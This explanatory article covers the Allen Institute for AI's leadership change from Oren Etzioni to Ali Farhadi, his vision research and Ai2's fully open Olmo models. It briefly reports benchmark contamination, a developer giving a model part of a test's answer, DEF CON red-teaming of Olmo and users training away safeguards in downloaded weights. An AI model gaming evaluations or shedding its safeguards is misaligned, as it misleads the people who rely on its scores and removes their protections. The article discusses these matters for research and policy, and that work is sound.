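# The Allen Institute for AI's change of leadership from Oren Etzioni to Ali Farhadi

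## How did Ai2 pass from Oren Etzioni to Ali Farhadi?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle with about 200 staff. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen launched it in January 2014 and funded it through his holding company, Vulcan. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist from the University of Washington, was its first chief executive and stayed until 30 September 2022. Peter Clark, one of the institute's founding members, then served as interim chief executive for ten months. Ali Farhadi, a computer vision researcher from the same university as Etzioni, became the second permanent chief executive on 31 July 2023 and left in March 2026. Under Farhadi, Ai2 became known for fully open language models, which it publishes with the data and code that produced them.

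A neural network is a mathematical system that learns a skill by analysing data. It stores what it learns in its weights, numbers that training adjusts until the network's output fits the examples. A generative language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text, usually to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. Google, OpenAI and others began building such networks from internet text around 2018, according to a New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted as *How could AI destroy humanity?* (2023). Chatbots such as ChatGPT grew out of that work.

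### The institute Etzioni built

Allen hired Etzioni in 2013. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that year that Etzioni was starting with fewer than ten people and planned to hire up to 20 more in the first year. Ai2's model was the Allen Institute for Brain Science, another of Allen's nonprofits, which he had started with $100 million and had recently given $300 million more. Interval Research, an earlier laboratory that Allen had backed, had closed in 2000 having accomplished little, and Etzioni said he would consider it a huge personal failure if that happened again.

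Allen wanted a program that could take a chapter of a textbook and answer the questions at the back, Etzioni recalled in Analytics India Magazine's *Paul Allen liked the fact that I wasn't an academic* (2022). Allen did not want another university department or a group that existed to write more papers. Before Ai2, he had pursued machine question-answering through a project called Digital Aristotle, and the work continued at Ai2 in a team called Aristo, under Clark. In December 2014, Etzioni wrote that software at the time could not pass a science test for fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old. Aristo's aims have since widened. On his own page, Clark describes a team of 15 building AI agents that reason, explain themselves and keep improving, especially in scientific discovery.

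The institute's most widely used product was Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers. It combines data mining, language processing and computer vision to find relevant research, and it began with about three million computer science papers, as Xconomy reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*. By 2022 it had more than seven million users a month. Ai2 also released AllenNLP, a software library for language research, and two conservation platforms, EarthRanger and Skylight. Although Allen was wary of papers, Ai2's researchers had published nearly 700 by June 2022, when it had more than 200 staff.

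Allen also wanted Ai2 to create companies. Its startup incubator gave founders advice, technical help and access to researchers, typically for a 9% stake, and a separate fund could invest up to $500,000 in each new company. By June 2022 the incubator had produced 19 companies in six years. They had raised $164 million in venture capital, employed about 500 people and had a combined valuation of $767 million. However, this did not give Ai2 an income. A 9% share of that valuation comes to about $69 million on paper, before later investors dilute it, and Ai2 was spending $100 million a year. Etzioni left the incubator's proceeds out of his long-term budget and joked to GeekWire that he wanted the incubator off his profit-and-loss account.

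Investors complained instead that too few of Ai2's own researchers were starting companies. Outside entrepreneurs had founded most of the startups. The clearest exception was Xnor.ai, which Farhadi and a colleague started at Ai2 before the incubator formally existed. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million.

Under Etzioni, Ai2 had doubted the approach that soon came to dominate the field. OpenAI was training ever larger language models such as GPT-3, but Ai2 thought scale alone would probably not produce general intelligence, because machines also lacked common sense. A team under the researcher Yejin Choi was trying to supply it in a project called Mosaic. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president who sat on Ai2's board and also worked with OpenAI, told GeekWire in 2022 that one could almost put the two organisations at "opposite ends of a philosophical spectrum". Etzioni told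 Analytics India Magazine more bluntly that language models were mirrors that reflected their input, and that scaling them up would only give "a bigger mirror". He thought the field had made no real progress on framing problems, understanding context or common sense.

That last judgement soon looked wrong. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later and GPT-4 the following March, and Ai2 had announced its own large language model by the time it named a new chief executive.

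Etzioni was also a prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk from AI. In a December 2014 essay, which the University of Washington excerpted as *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that popular fear of AI comes from confusing intelligence with autonomy, as if a calculator might start making calculations on its own. In *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (2018), he asked governments to regulate applications of AI and keep it out of weapons, but to leave research alone. In a February 2020 essay, which a critic reproduced with objections in *Response to Oren Etzioni*, he proposed watching for "canaries", new abilities that would give early warning of human-level AI and leave ample time to build off-switches.

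In 2016 Etzioni surveyed AI researchers about when superintelligence would arrive, and took the common answer, more than 25 years, to mean that they saw no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the survey had never asked about a threat. Russell had himself given that answer, and he was worried. The critic of the 2020 essay also doubted that preparation could wait for Etzioni's canaries. One canary was a voice assistant able to hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic, and ChatGPT could do much the same in text before Ai2 had found Etzioni's successor. Etzioni still argues with those who expect catastrophe, but in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (2026) he agrees with Tegmark, an MIT professor, that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only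 the access they need.

### The money in 2022

Allen had kept adding to his original commitment. In February 2018 he promised Ai2 another $125 million, according to *Why Stereo Systems Won't Turn into the Death Star*, an interview with Etzioni (Pasovsky, 2018). Allen died that October. His sister, Jody Allen, became executor and trustee of his estate, which included sports teams and real estate, and observers expected her to sell or spin off many of the holdings.

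Ai2 looked safer than most of them. Etzioni told GeekWire in 2022 that the institute had $100 million for the year, more than 95% of it from the estate, and that the estate had committed to supporting Ai2 in perpetuity. Ai2 and the estate were still drawing up a ten-year plan to set the amounts for 2023 to 2033, on the assumption that the estate's contribution would rise above $100 million over time and that Ai2 would raise more money itself.

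It is hard to tell how firm this promise was. All the public figures came from Etzioni, and when GeekWire questioned Vulcan, a representative referred the reporters back to Ai2. A promise of support in perpetuity also means little without a stated sum. Ai2 did not mention the plan or the state of its funding when it announced Etzioni's successor a year later. (Its main backer today is the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation that grew out of Allen's instructions for his estate.) When the board began looking for a new chief executive, one donor covered nearly the whole budget and, as far as the public record shows, the amount for the following year had not been settled.

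### Etzioni's departure

Etzioni announced on 15 June 2022 that he would step down as chief executive on 30 September. He would stay on as a board member and adviser and become technical director of the incubator. In a statement GeekWire quoted, he called the job the honour of a lifetime and thanked Allen and the staff. Ana Mari Cauce, a board member and president of the University of Washington, credited him with making Ai2 a "research powerhouse". The board said it was forming a search committee.

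Nobody gave a reason. Etzioni's quoted statement contains none, and he was unavailable for comment that day.

In an interview published on 17 June, Etzioni told Analytics India Magazine, "I became increasingly impatient with the steady, incremental progress of the field." He added that he felt he was getting old and that everything was moving very slowly. The article's next sentence begins "At the time" and describes Allen looking for new fields to fund, and Etzioni then describes how Allen's team recruited him. In that context, the impatience belongs to about 2013 and explains why he left the university for Ai2. It is poor evidence about his later resignation, although it is easily mistaken for an explanation because the quotation comes straight after the news that he had resigned, and the magazine's AI-drafted summary also puts the two side by side.

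Etzioni kept a seat on the board, which makes an open break unlikely. He decided to leave before ChatGPT existed, so it cannot have prompted the decision, although GPT-3 had been out for two years and Ai2 was already competing with OpenAI for attention, staff and computing power. He was plainly enthusiastic about the incubator and moved to a role there. That would fit a wish to return to startups, since he had co-founded several before Ai2, but he did not say so publicly at the time. There is also no documented link between his departure and the unfinished funding plan.

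Etzioni later founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit that fights political deepfakes. His University of Washington profile also lists him as a venture partner at Madrona, a Seattle investment firm. He co-founded and invested in Vercept, a startup led by former Ai2 researchers, and called it "sad" when Anthropic bought the company in February 2026, according to GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*.

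### Clark's ten months and the search

Clark took over on 1 October 2022. He had been at Ai2 from the beginning. Before that, he worked at Vulcan, where he was one of the people who interviewed Etzioni when Allen's team recruited him. Clark said publicly that he was honoured to carry on Ai2's work and to contribute to Allen's legacy.

Ai2's October 2022 newsletter gives some idea of the institute he inherited. The top story was Choi's MacArthur fellowship for her work in computational linguistics, and Clark's appointment appeared further down. Below that, the newsletter linked to a new software library that used reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models, rewarding the outputs people prefer. Similar methods helped turn raw language models into usable chatbots. Ai2 had doubts about scale, but its researchers were already working on generative AI techniques before ChatGPT appeared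 and well before Farhadi returned.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, two months into Clark's term. The board had begun its search in one market and had to finish it in another, with large companies competing harder than ever for anyone who could lead AI research. Ai2 did not stand still in the meantime. In May 2023, with Clark still in charge, it announced Olmo, its planned open language model. (Clark would step in as interim chief executive a second time in March 2026, when Farhadi left.)

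The search took nearly a year. Ed Lazowska, a computer science professor at the University of Washington, ran it with two fellow board members, Peter Lee of Microsoft and Bill Hilf, the chief executive of Vulcan. They started with more than 50 prospects and narrowed the list to six finalists, whom Lazowska described to GeekWire as "really extraordinary". He said Farhadi was their top choice. The names of the other five are not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them would have taken Ai2 in another direction.

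Two of the three searchers had an obvious institutional interest in the result. Hilf ran the holding company through which Allen had funded Ai2. Lazowska taught in the same school as Farhadi and welcomed the appointment partly because it would preserve the "extremely close relationship" between Ai2 and the school, which Etzioni had cultivated. This does not make Farhadi a surprising choice on the merits, but the search began with more than 50 names and ended with a former Ai2 team leader from the school that had also supplied the first chief executive.

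### The board's choice

Ai2 announced Farhadi's appointment on 20 June 2023, effective 31 July. He was leaving Apple, where he led work on machine learning, and was expected to keep his university post.

The board's published reasons for choosing Farhadi were mostly about the range of his experience. In the announcement from Ai2 (2023), Lee called him a rare leader who "combines expertise as an executive, entrepreneur, academic, and researcher", and praised his ability to turn deep research into products. Other board members similarly told GeekWire that he had run a startup and had also been a leader inside a very large company. These criteria were fairly conservative, since Allen had asked in 2013 for an institute that did more than publish, and they would have suited Etzioni too.

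In his own statement, Farhadi said the world needed "truly open and transparent AI research", with data, algorithms and models available to everyone. He called this a radical approach that the next generation of AI would depend on. Lee's statement does not mention openness. Lazowska came closer when he told GeekWire that Ai2 mattered because it was independent, answered to no corporation, and had Olmo, "something of great importance that a university can't do and a company won't do". Ai2 had announced Olmo a month before it named Farhadi, and more than two months before his first day.

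## What had Farhadi done before he became chief executive?

Farhadi made his career in computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images. He received his doctorate from the University of Illinois in 2011, where he studied under David Forsyth. The university's computer science department (Illinois CS) described his research there as work on recognising objects and human activities and on learning to describe objects. After a postdoctoral post at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, he joined the University of Washington in autumn 2012. Its computer science department (UW CSE, 2012) highlighted his paper on "visual phrases", which had won the best student paper award at CVPR, a leading vision conference. A visual phrase is a combination, such as a person riding a horse, that a program learns to recognise as a single thing.

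Farhadi joined Ai2 in 2015 to build its computer vision team, now called PRIOR, and kept his university post. He also led Project Plato, which UW CSE (2017) described as an attempt to go beyond recognising objects and reach visual "common sense". Yejin Choi's Mosaic project had a similar aim for language.

In an October 2023 talk, transcribed in Madrona's *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi*, Farhadi explained what he meant by understanding a scene. About ten years earlier, he had been asked to pose a problem that AI could not solve within a decade. He picked a video of a crow watching a fisherman at a hole in the Arctic. The crow pulls up the line with its beak, steps on it to keep it from slipping back, and flies off when the fisherman returns. By 2023, a vision model could describe most of the video, and GPT-4 could use the description to suggest what a crow might do, although it missed the crow's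 goal and the sequence of actions. Farhadi joked that he had failed at his task because AI had made so much progress on the problem in under ten years.

His best-known paper is on YOLO, a system that finds the objects in an image and draws a box around each. An earlier system, R-CNN, picked out about 2,000 regions that might contain an object and ran a classifier on each, which took more than 40 seconds per image. In *You Only Look Once*, Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015) ran one network over the whole image once. The network divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes for each cell, a confidence score for each box and the likely type of object in the cell. It predicts all 98 boxes at once, and the program drops those with low scores. YOLO processed 45 images a second on a graphics chip, and a smaller version processed 155. It placed boxes less precisely than the best slow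 detectors and struggled with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds. Joseph Redmon was the paper's first author and Farhadi the last, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher, though Analytics India Magazine called Farhadi the man behind YOLO. YOLO is still among the most widely used detectors for real-time work, according to *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026).

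### XNOR-Net

YOLO was fast on a powerful graphics chip, which phones and cheap cameras lacked. AlexNet, a standard image classifier of the time, had 61 million weights, took up 249 megabytes and needed 1.5 billion high-precision operations to classify one image. In *XNOR-Net*, Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016) tried to fit such networks onto small devices by storing each weight as a single bit. Farhadi was again the last author.

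The weights in such a network come in groups called filters. A filter slides across the image, and at each position the network multiplies each of the filter's weights by the input value beneath it and adds up the results. This operation, called a convolution, accounts for most of the computing.

Rastegari and colleagues replaced each filter W with αB, where B contains only +1s and −1s and α is a single positive number. They chose B and α to make the squared difference between W and αB as small as possible. For a filter with n weights, that difference is

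α²n − 2α(W·B) + W·W

where W·B means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Only the middle term depends on B, so the best B makes W·B as large as possible, which happens when every sign in B matches the sign in W. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero then gives α = (W·B)/n, which is the mean absolute value of the weights.

If the original weights are W = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1, −0.7), their signs give B = (+1, −1, +1, −1), and α is (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.7)/4 = 0.4. The network then uses (0.4, −0.4, 0.4, −0.4) in place of W. The first two weights change by only 0.1 each, but 0.1 becomes four times too large and −0.7 shrinks by almost half. The total squared error is 0.20. Using the signs alone would raise it to 1.64.

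The 32-fold memory saving comes from replacing each 32-bit weight with a one-bit sign. The filter also has to store α, but this adds little because all its weights share it. A typical filter in the paper has 2,304 weights, so it shrinks from 73,728 bits to 2,336, a factor of 31.6. At about that rate, AlexNet would shrink from 249 megabytes to roughly 8.

Binary weights alone increase speed much less. Multiplying by +1 or −1 only means adding or subtracting the input, so the network needs no multiplication inside the convolution and runs about twice as fast. There is no speedup on processors that can multiply and add in a single step.

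The large speed-up comes from making the inputs binary too. The product of two signs is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. If a computer stores +1 as 1 and −1 as 0, it can compare them with a basic logic operation called XNOR, which outputs 1 when two bits match. The computer then only has to count the matches. If the input signs are (+1, +1, +1, −1), they match B in three places and differ in one, so the sum is 3 − 1 = 2. The network multiplies this by α and by a similar scaling factor for the input. A processor of the time could handle 64 such bits in one clock cycle, which in theory made a typical convolution 62 times faster. Rastegari and colleagues measured a 58-fold speed-up for one convolution on an ordinary processor, excluding memory access time. The researchers kept the first and last layers at full precision, because binary arithmetic gains little there.

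Each training step changes the weights only slightly, usually too little to flip a sign, so a network that stored only signs would hardly learn. Rastegari and colleagues therefore kept a full-precision copy of the weights during training. They used the binary weights to compute the outputs and errors, then applied the corrections to the full-precision copy. They no longer needed that copy after training.

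They tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The table gives the percentage of test images for which each network's first guess was right.

| Network | Full precision | Binary weights only | Binary weights and inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.6 | 56.8 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.3 | 60.8 | 51.2 |
| GoogLeNet variant | 71.3 | 65.5 | not reported |

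With binary weights alone, AlexNet lost no accuracy, but the newer ResNet-18 lost 8.5 percentage points. With binary inputs as well, AlexNet lost 12.4 points and ResNet-18 lost 18.1, which left ResNet-18 less accurate than an ordinary AlexNet. The paper's two most striking results, the 58-fold speed-up and the unchanged accuracy, therefore came from different versions of the method. XNOR-Net, the version with binary weights and inputs, was still a large advance on earlier binary networks, scoring 44.2% on AlexNet against 27.9% for the best previous method.

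### Xnor.ai

Farhadi and Mohammad Rastegari, the paper's first author, turned this research into a company, Xnor.ai, which Ai2 spun out in 2017. It sold AI that ran on the device itself, so a camera could analyse video without an internet connection. Not sending the video to a data centre also kept the images private and avoided cloud fees. Ai2 and Madrona invested $2.6 million at the start, and Madrona led a further $12 million round a year later, according to GeekWire. The staff grew from six to a reported 70 or more.

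Farhadi was Xnor's first chief executive. In 2018 Jon Gelsey, who had run the software company Auth0, took over, and Farhadi became "chief Xnor officer", in charge of engineering. Ai2's board later cited his experience as a startup chief executive, though he had held that job only in the company's early years.

In May 2019 the company launched AI2GO, a platform with more than a hundred ready-made models that developers could add to their devices with a few lines of code (*Xnor Releases AI2GO*, 2019). It also built a gadget that monitored grocery shelves and a chip that could detect people while running on solar power or a coin-sized battery.

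Its most visible customer was Wyze, a Seattle maker of low-cost security cameras. In July 2019 Wyze added person detection from Xnor.ai, so that its cameras would alert owners to a person but not to a tree moving in the wind. Wyze leased the software for a limited upfront payment and gave the feature to its users free. The lease let Xnor.ai cancel at any time without a reason, and it had done so by November 2019, according to Wyze's *An update regarding Person Detection*. Wyze began removing the feature in January 2020 and released its own replacement that September. Mozilla's *Wyze Cam V2* noted that customers would need a subscription to keep using the replacement from October.

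The $200 million estimate for the sale to Apple came from unnamed sources who spoke to GeekWire in January 2020, and neither company confirmed it. If it is right, Apple paid nearly 14 times what investors had put in. Farhadi later told the newsletter The AI Economy that there had been several offers and that Apple's "made more sense for us".

There is no public proof that Xnor.ai ended its contract with Wyze because of the coming sale. MacRumors' *Apple's Acquisition of AI Company Leaves Wyze Cameras Without People Detection* (2020) noted that it was not publicly known whether Xnor.ai was already planning a sale when it ended the contract. Xnor.ai refused to give GeekWire a reason.

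Xnor.ai had worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone footage with AI. Apple also appears to have ended that work after buying the company, according to The Information's *Apple Ends AI Startup's Work on 'Project Maven' After Acquisition* (2020), which relied on one unnamed source.

### The Apple years

Farhadi spent about three and a half years at Apple. Ai2's official biography says he led the company's "next-generation machine learning efforts", and 9to5Mac's *Apple's 'next-gen machine learning' leader departs for AI non-profit* called him one of its key machine learning executives. John Giannandrea, a senior vice president, was in charge of Apple's AI overall. Apple declined to discuss what it did with Xnor.ai's technology. Farhadi declined to give The AI Economy any specifics in 2024, though he hinted some of his work was visible in Apple's products.

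His academic interests are much better documented. In the October 2023 talk, he described combining several fine-tuned copies of the same model by averaging their weights. Running ten models together normally takes ten times as much computation as running one, but the averaged model takes no more than a single copy and can be more accurate than any of them. Researchers also trained a model to be toxic, worked out how its weights had changed, and moved the original model's weights in the opposite direction. Farhadi said that this made the model ten times less toxic without reducing its accuracy. He also described a compact way of representing images that could index a billion of them in eight gigabytes of memory.

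The talk also covered THOR, Ai2's long-running project to build simulated houses where software agents learn to move around and handle objects. About ten years earlier, agents got from one place to another only about 10% of the time. The biggest improvement came from generating many more houses to train in, which Farhadi compared to training a language model on more text.

### What he brought to the job

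Much of this work was about getting more out of limited computing power, which was useful at Ai2 because it had far less money than the companies it was competing with. Farhadi had also run a company and built products for paying customers. Both YOLO and XNOR-Net came with public code, so he was used to giving other researchers something they could run and change. Xnor.ai, by contrast, only leased its software to Wyze, whose customers lost the feature that used it when the lease ended.

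However, there is no public record of Farhadi leading the development of a large language model before 2023, and Ai2 had just committed to building one. Shrinking a network to fit on a camera is very different from training a huge one on a supercomputer. Farhadi understood how language models worked and borrowed ideas from them, but his research was mostly about images and physical environments. Before Apple, he had not run an organisation of Ai2's size either, since Xnor.ai had only about a third as many people when Apple bought it. His job at Apple may have filled some of these gaps, but too little about it is public to tell.

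## How did Ai2 come to build fully open generative models, and what was Farhadi's part?

Ai2 announced Olmo in May 2023, a month before it named Farhadi its new leader, calling it a language model "by scientists, for scientists". GeekWire reported that Olmo would have 70 billion parameters (another word for weights) and would probably come out in early 2024. Hanna Hajishirzi and Noah Smith, who both worked at Ai2 and taught at the University of Washington, led the project. The computing time came from LUMI, a public supercomputer in Finland that ranked third in the world in November 2022.

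Ai2 originally planned to release much more than the weights. In its own notice, LUMI listed the data, the code used to create it, the training code, the training curves and the evaluation benchmarks among the things Ai2 would share. Farhadi may have discussed Olmo with the board during the search, but there is no public evidence that he helped plan it.

Ai2 had also made releases like this before. In a written statement to a US Senate forum in late 2023, Farhadi pointed to ELMo, a language model that Ai2 had published in 2018 with its weights, code and a detailed paper. Other researchers built better models by working on its limitations.

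### Open weights and full openness

Companies often call a model "open" when they have published only its weights. People can use and adapt the finished model but can't see how the company made it. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code and usually copies of the model saved during training, called checkpoints.

| What an outside researcher wants to do | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
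| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the model privately and study its answers | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune it for a new task | Yes | Yes |
| Search the training data for questions from a test | No | Yes |
| Compare the model at different points in training | Usually not | Yes |
| Change the data or code and train it again | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem in research on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Some experiments on open-weight models had found that spurious rewards worked as well as real ones. One possible explanation is that the models had already seen the test questions in training, but researchers cannot check this without the training data. For Olmo 3, Ai2 published the data and removed the overlap between its reinforcement learning problems and the earlier training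 text.

Researchers outside Ai2 have used this access. Yuan He, formerly of Oxford, used Olmo to study how often names appear in training data and how that frequency affects a model's handling of equivalent facts. He told Ai2 that the work was possible because Olmo was fully open. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used two generations of Olmo alongside older models to study how language models acquire language.

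Farhadi described openness to the Senate forum as a spectrum, but he considered a model open only if its developer released the training data, weights, training configuration, evaluations and documentation. In February 2025 he told the Associated Press that open-weight models such as Meta's were "great" but "aren't open source". Some of Ai2's own best-known models didn't meet his standard either.

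### From Olmo to Olmo 3

Ai2 released the first Olmo on 1 February 2024, on schedule but with 7 billion parameters instead of the planned 70 billion. *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) reported that Olmo averaged 69.3 on eight tests, mostly of common sense and simple science. That was close to the 70.5 scored by Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, a good open-weight model, and above the 63.0 scored by Pythia, an earlier model with open data.

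Ai2 did not explain the smaller size in its release statement. GeekWire reported that the next version would probably have 70 billion parameters, and the programmer Simon Willison wrote that a 65-billion version was coming. But the largest models in the next two generations, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, had 32 billion.

By March 2025 Ai2 had trained a smaller model than it originally planned, but on more text, and had used more computation than the planned model would have needed with the first Olmo's amount of text. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training the planned 70-billion-parameter model on the first Olmo's 2.46 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations. Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 6.6 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10²⁴.

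In September 2024 Ai2 released Molmo, a family of models that answer questions about images. The researchers needed detailed image descriptions but didn't want to generate them with a competitor's model, according to *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Christopher Clark and colleagues, 2024). People asked to type descriptions wrote too little, so the researchers had people describe each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds. A language model then turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words. In a test of which answers people preferred, the largest Molmo, with 72 billion parameters, came second to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

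That model was built on Qwen2, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it was not fully open. Its image-reading component came from OpenAI. Using that component also weakens Farhadi's claim to The AI Economy that Molmo needed roughly 0.0001 as many images as Meta's competing models. He counted only the images Ai2 had used, about 700,000, and not those OpenAI had used to train the component.

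In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues published *Tülu 3*, a recipe for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. They trained a model first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with a method they named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a maths question, and gets a reward only if its answer is correct. On the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, this last step raised the score on a set of competition maths problems from 59.9 to 67.3.

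The 405-billion-parameter version averaged 80.7 across Ai2's tests, against 75.9 for DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 81.6 for GPT-4o. Most of its lead over DeepSeek V3 came from safety tests. Without them, the three models averaged 80.0, 79.0 and 80.5 respectively. Ai2 had again used a base model it had not trained, this time Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta's own assistant built on that base is a better comparison, and it averaged 79.0. Ai2 had improved on Meta's post-training and published how it did so, but nobody outside Meta could inspect the base model's training data.

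In March 2025, Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B, a fully open model. Ai2 announced it as the first such model to outperform OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Both were small or ageing models by then.

Olmo 3 followed in November 2025, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its main addition was Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering. On AIME 2025, a hard maths competition for American school students, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had scored 0.9%. Olmo 3.1 Think, an update with more reinforcement learning, scored 78.1%, while Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 3 scored 70.9%. It did worse than Qwen 3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 57.5% against 67.3%. Ettinger and colleagues estimated that Ai2 had trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3.

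### What Farhadi added

The papers give little reason to credit Farhadi with the technical work on Olmo. The first Olmo paper does not list him as an author. The OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 papers list him near the end and mark Smith and Hajishirzi, but not him, as core contributors. Tülu 3 seems to have started among the researchers. Nathan Lambert, who led Ai2's post-training work, recalled in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he began "rounding everyone up" for it in the summer of 2024.

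OLMo 2's training has one visible link to Farhadi's own research. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini et al., 2025) describes running the last stage of base training several times and averaging the resulting weights, much like the method Farhadi had presented in his October 2023 talk. Nothing published shows that he suggested it. Molmo was closer to his field than OLMo 2, and he was the second-to-last author of its paper.

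Farhadi's influence is easier to see in what Ai2 chose to work on. He told The AI Economy that the institute had spent its first decade proving itself and would now do "fewer but bigger things". He named three priorities: open AI, a research assistant for scientists, and conservation and climate work. He put open AI, including Olmo, at the top of the list, even though his background was in vision and Olmo had begun before he became chief executive.

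Ai2 released 111 models in 2024, according to GeekWire (2025), but many were variations of the same models. Tülu 3 alone came in several sizes, with a separate download for each training stage. The count reflects how much Ai2 published, not how many large projects it had, so it is consistent with running fewer, bigger projects.

Farhadi also wanted more people to be able to use the models. He told GeekWire that Ai2 had realised openness was not enough, and the institute began releasing public demos. In February 2025 it released an iPhone app that ran one of its models without an internet connection, which was close to what he had tried to do with XNOR-Net. He planned to apply the models to practical problems next, starting with cancer research.

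On 14 August 2025, Ai2 received the largest outside commitment of Farhadi's tenure, $152 million over five years for a programme called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The US National Science Foundation contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. The programme was to build fully open models trained on scientific data and literature, which researchers could use to analyse results, write code and connect new findings to old ones. Early applications were to include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do. The NSF reasoned that training powerful models had become too expensive for university laboratories, which limited what academics could study.

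Farhadi had asked the Senate forum in 2023 for almost exactly this kind of public investment in computing power, data and evaluation. But Ai2 (2025) announced that Smith was the principal investigator and Hajishirzi was one of four co-leaders. Smith and Hajishirzi had led Olmo before Farhadi arrived, and two years later they were leading its biggest grant.

### Trust and the risk of misuse

Farhadi was Ai2's main public advocate for openness. At a June 2024 conference covered in Axios' *Allen Institute CEO*, he argued that the industry had lost the public's trust by deploying AI "prematurely at scale". He thought companies could not regain it until they understood how their models produced particular outputs, which would require giving researchers the training data.

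An obvious objection to open models is that a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or fix a fault for everyone at once, but a user who has downloaded the weights can keep the faulty version or train away its safeguards. When Ai2 released Olmo, Axios' *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024) noted the worry that open models could be harder to regulate. Meta had championed open weights, but by 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had signalled that it might hold back future models, partly over safety, according to GeekWire.

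Farhadi told the Senate forum that "closed and safe are not synonyms". In 2024 he asked whether people would rather have only a handful of experts able to fix a threat, or "millions of experts who can jump on the call". This is a good argument for openness as a way to find faults. At the DEF CON hacker convention that August, for example, outsiders tried to make Olmo misbehave. The argument is weaker when applied to misuse, because someone who wants to do harm has no reason to install the fix.

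He had also told the Senate forum that Ai2 released its work, when possible, under a licence that restricted harmful uses. Two or three months later, Ai2 released Olmo's weights under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence without such restrictions, and kept the restrictive licence for the data. Farhadi later gave a good reason to doubt that licences would help much. In an argument about policy, he said to The AI Economy that telling people "do not misuse it in the following ways" would not make a model any safer. He thought safety was mainly a technical problem, since nobody could yet reliably control what a model had learned.

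Olmo itself probably added little risk, because anyone who wanted a capable model to misuse could already download a stronger one from Meta or Alibaba. But this argument holds only while Olmo is weaker than those models, and Farhadi wanted fully open models to catch up.

### Testing models that trail the frontier

Farhadi told the New York Times in 2023, "We're pushing for a glass box." He wanted researchers to see inside a model before trying to explain its behaviour. Hajishirzi compared studying language models without their training data to "studying the solar system without a telescope".

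Farhadi told The AI Economy that one model had scored so high on a benchmark dataset Ai2 had built that he thought the result was impossible. He later learned that the developers had given the model part of the answer, perhaps by accident. Someone with the full evaluation code and training data could look for a mistake like that instead of having to trust the published score.

But most people use closed models, and researchers who study Olmo are studying a weaker model. Lambert wrote on leaving Ai2 in 2026 that its models were "obviously" far from the frontier in performance, even compared with others of the same size. He also thought that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further behind. He told Turing Post that he did not expect open models ever to catch up with closed ones.

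Lambert still thought the work had been influential. He saw Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, which let other people study specific questions about training that Ai2 would never have had time to answer. At one leading university, he had met many graduate students building on Olmo. Hajishirzi (2026), in *OLMo 3*, reported more than 10 million downloads of the Olmo and Tülu models. Downloads are a crude measure of influence, since one person can download a model many times without publishing anything with it.

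Researchers can use a model that is a year or two behind the strongest ones to learn how repetition in the training data affects memory. But Olmo is less useful for studying abilities that only the strongest models have, including many of those that worry people most.

### Shared progress and who pays for it

Farhadi often said that AI was "born and raised in the open". In his October 2023 talk, published by Madrona, he complained that researchers who admired a closed model had to run hundreds of expensive experiments to work out how its makers had built it. If the makers published everything, he said, other researchers could start from that work.

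When DeepSeek's cheap and capable models drew wide attention in early 2025, Farhadi told GeekWire that Ai2 was celebrating "a proof point that open source will win". GeekWire added that parts of DeepSeek's approach followed Ai2's work, including the verifiable rewards in Tülu 3, though it gave no evidence that DeepSeek had taken the idea from Ai2. DeepSeek's models were also only open-weight, so their success supports publishing weights and methods but does not show that developers need to release their training data as well.

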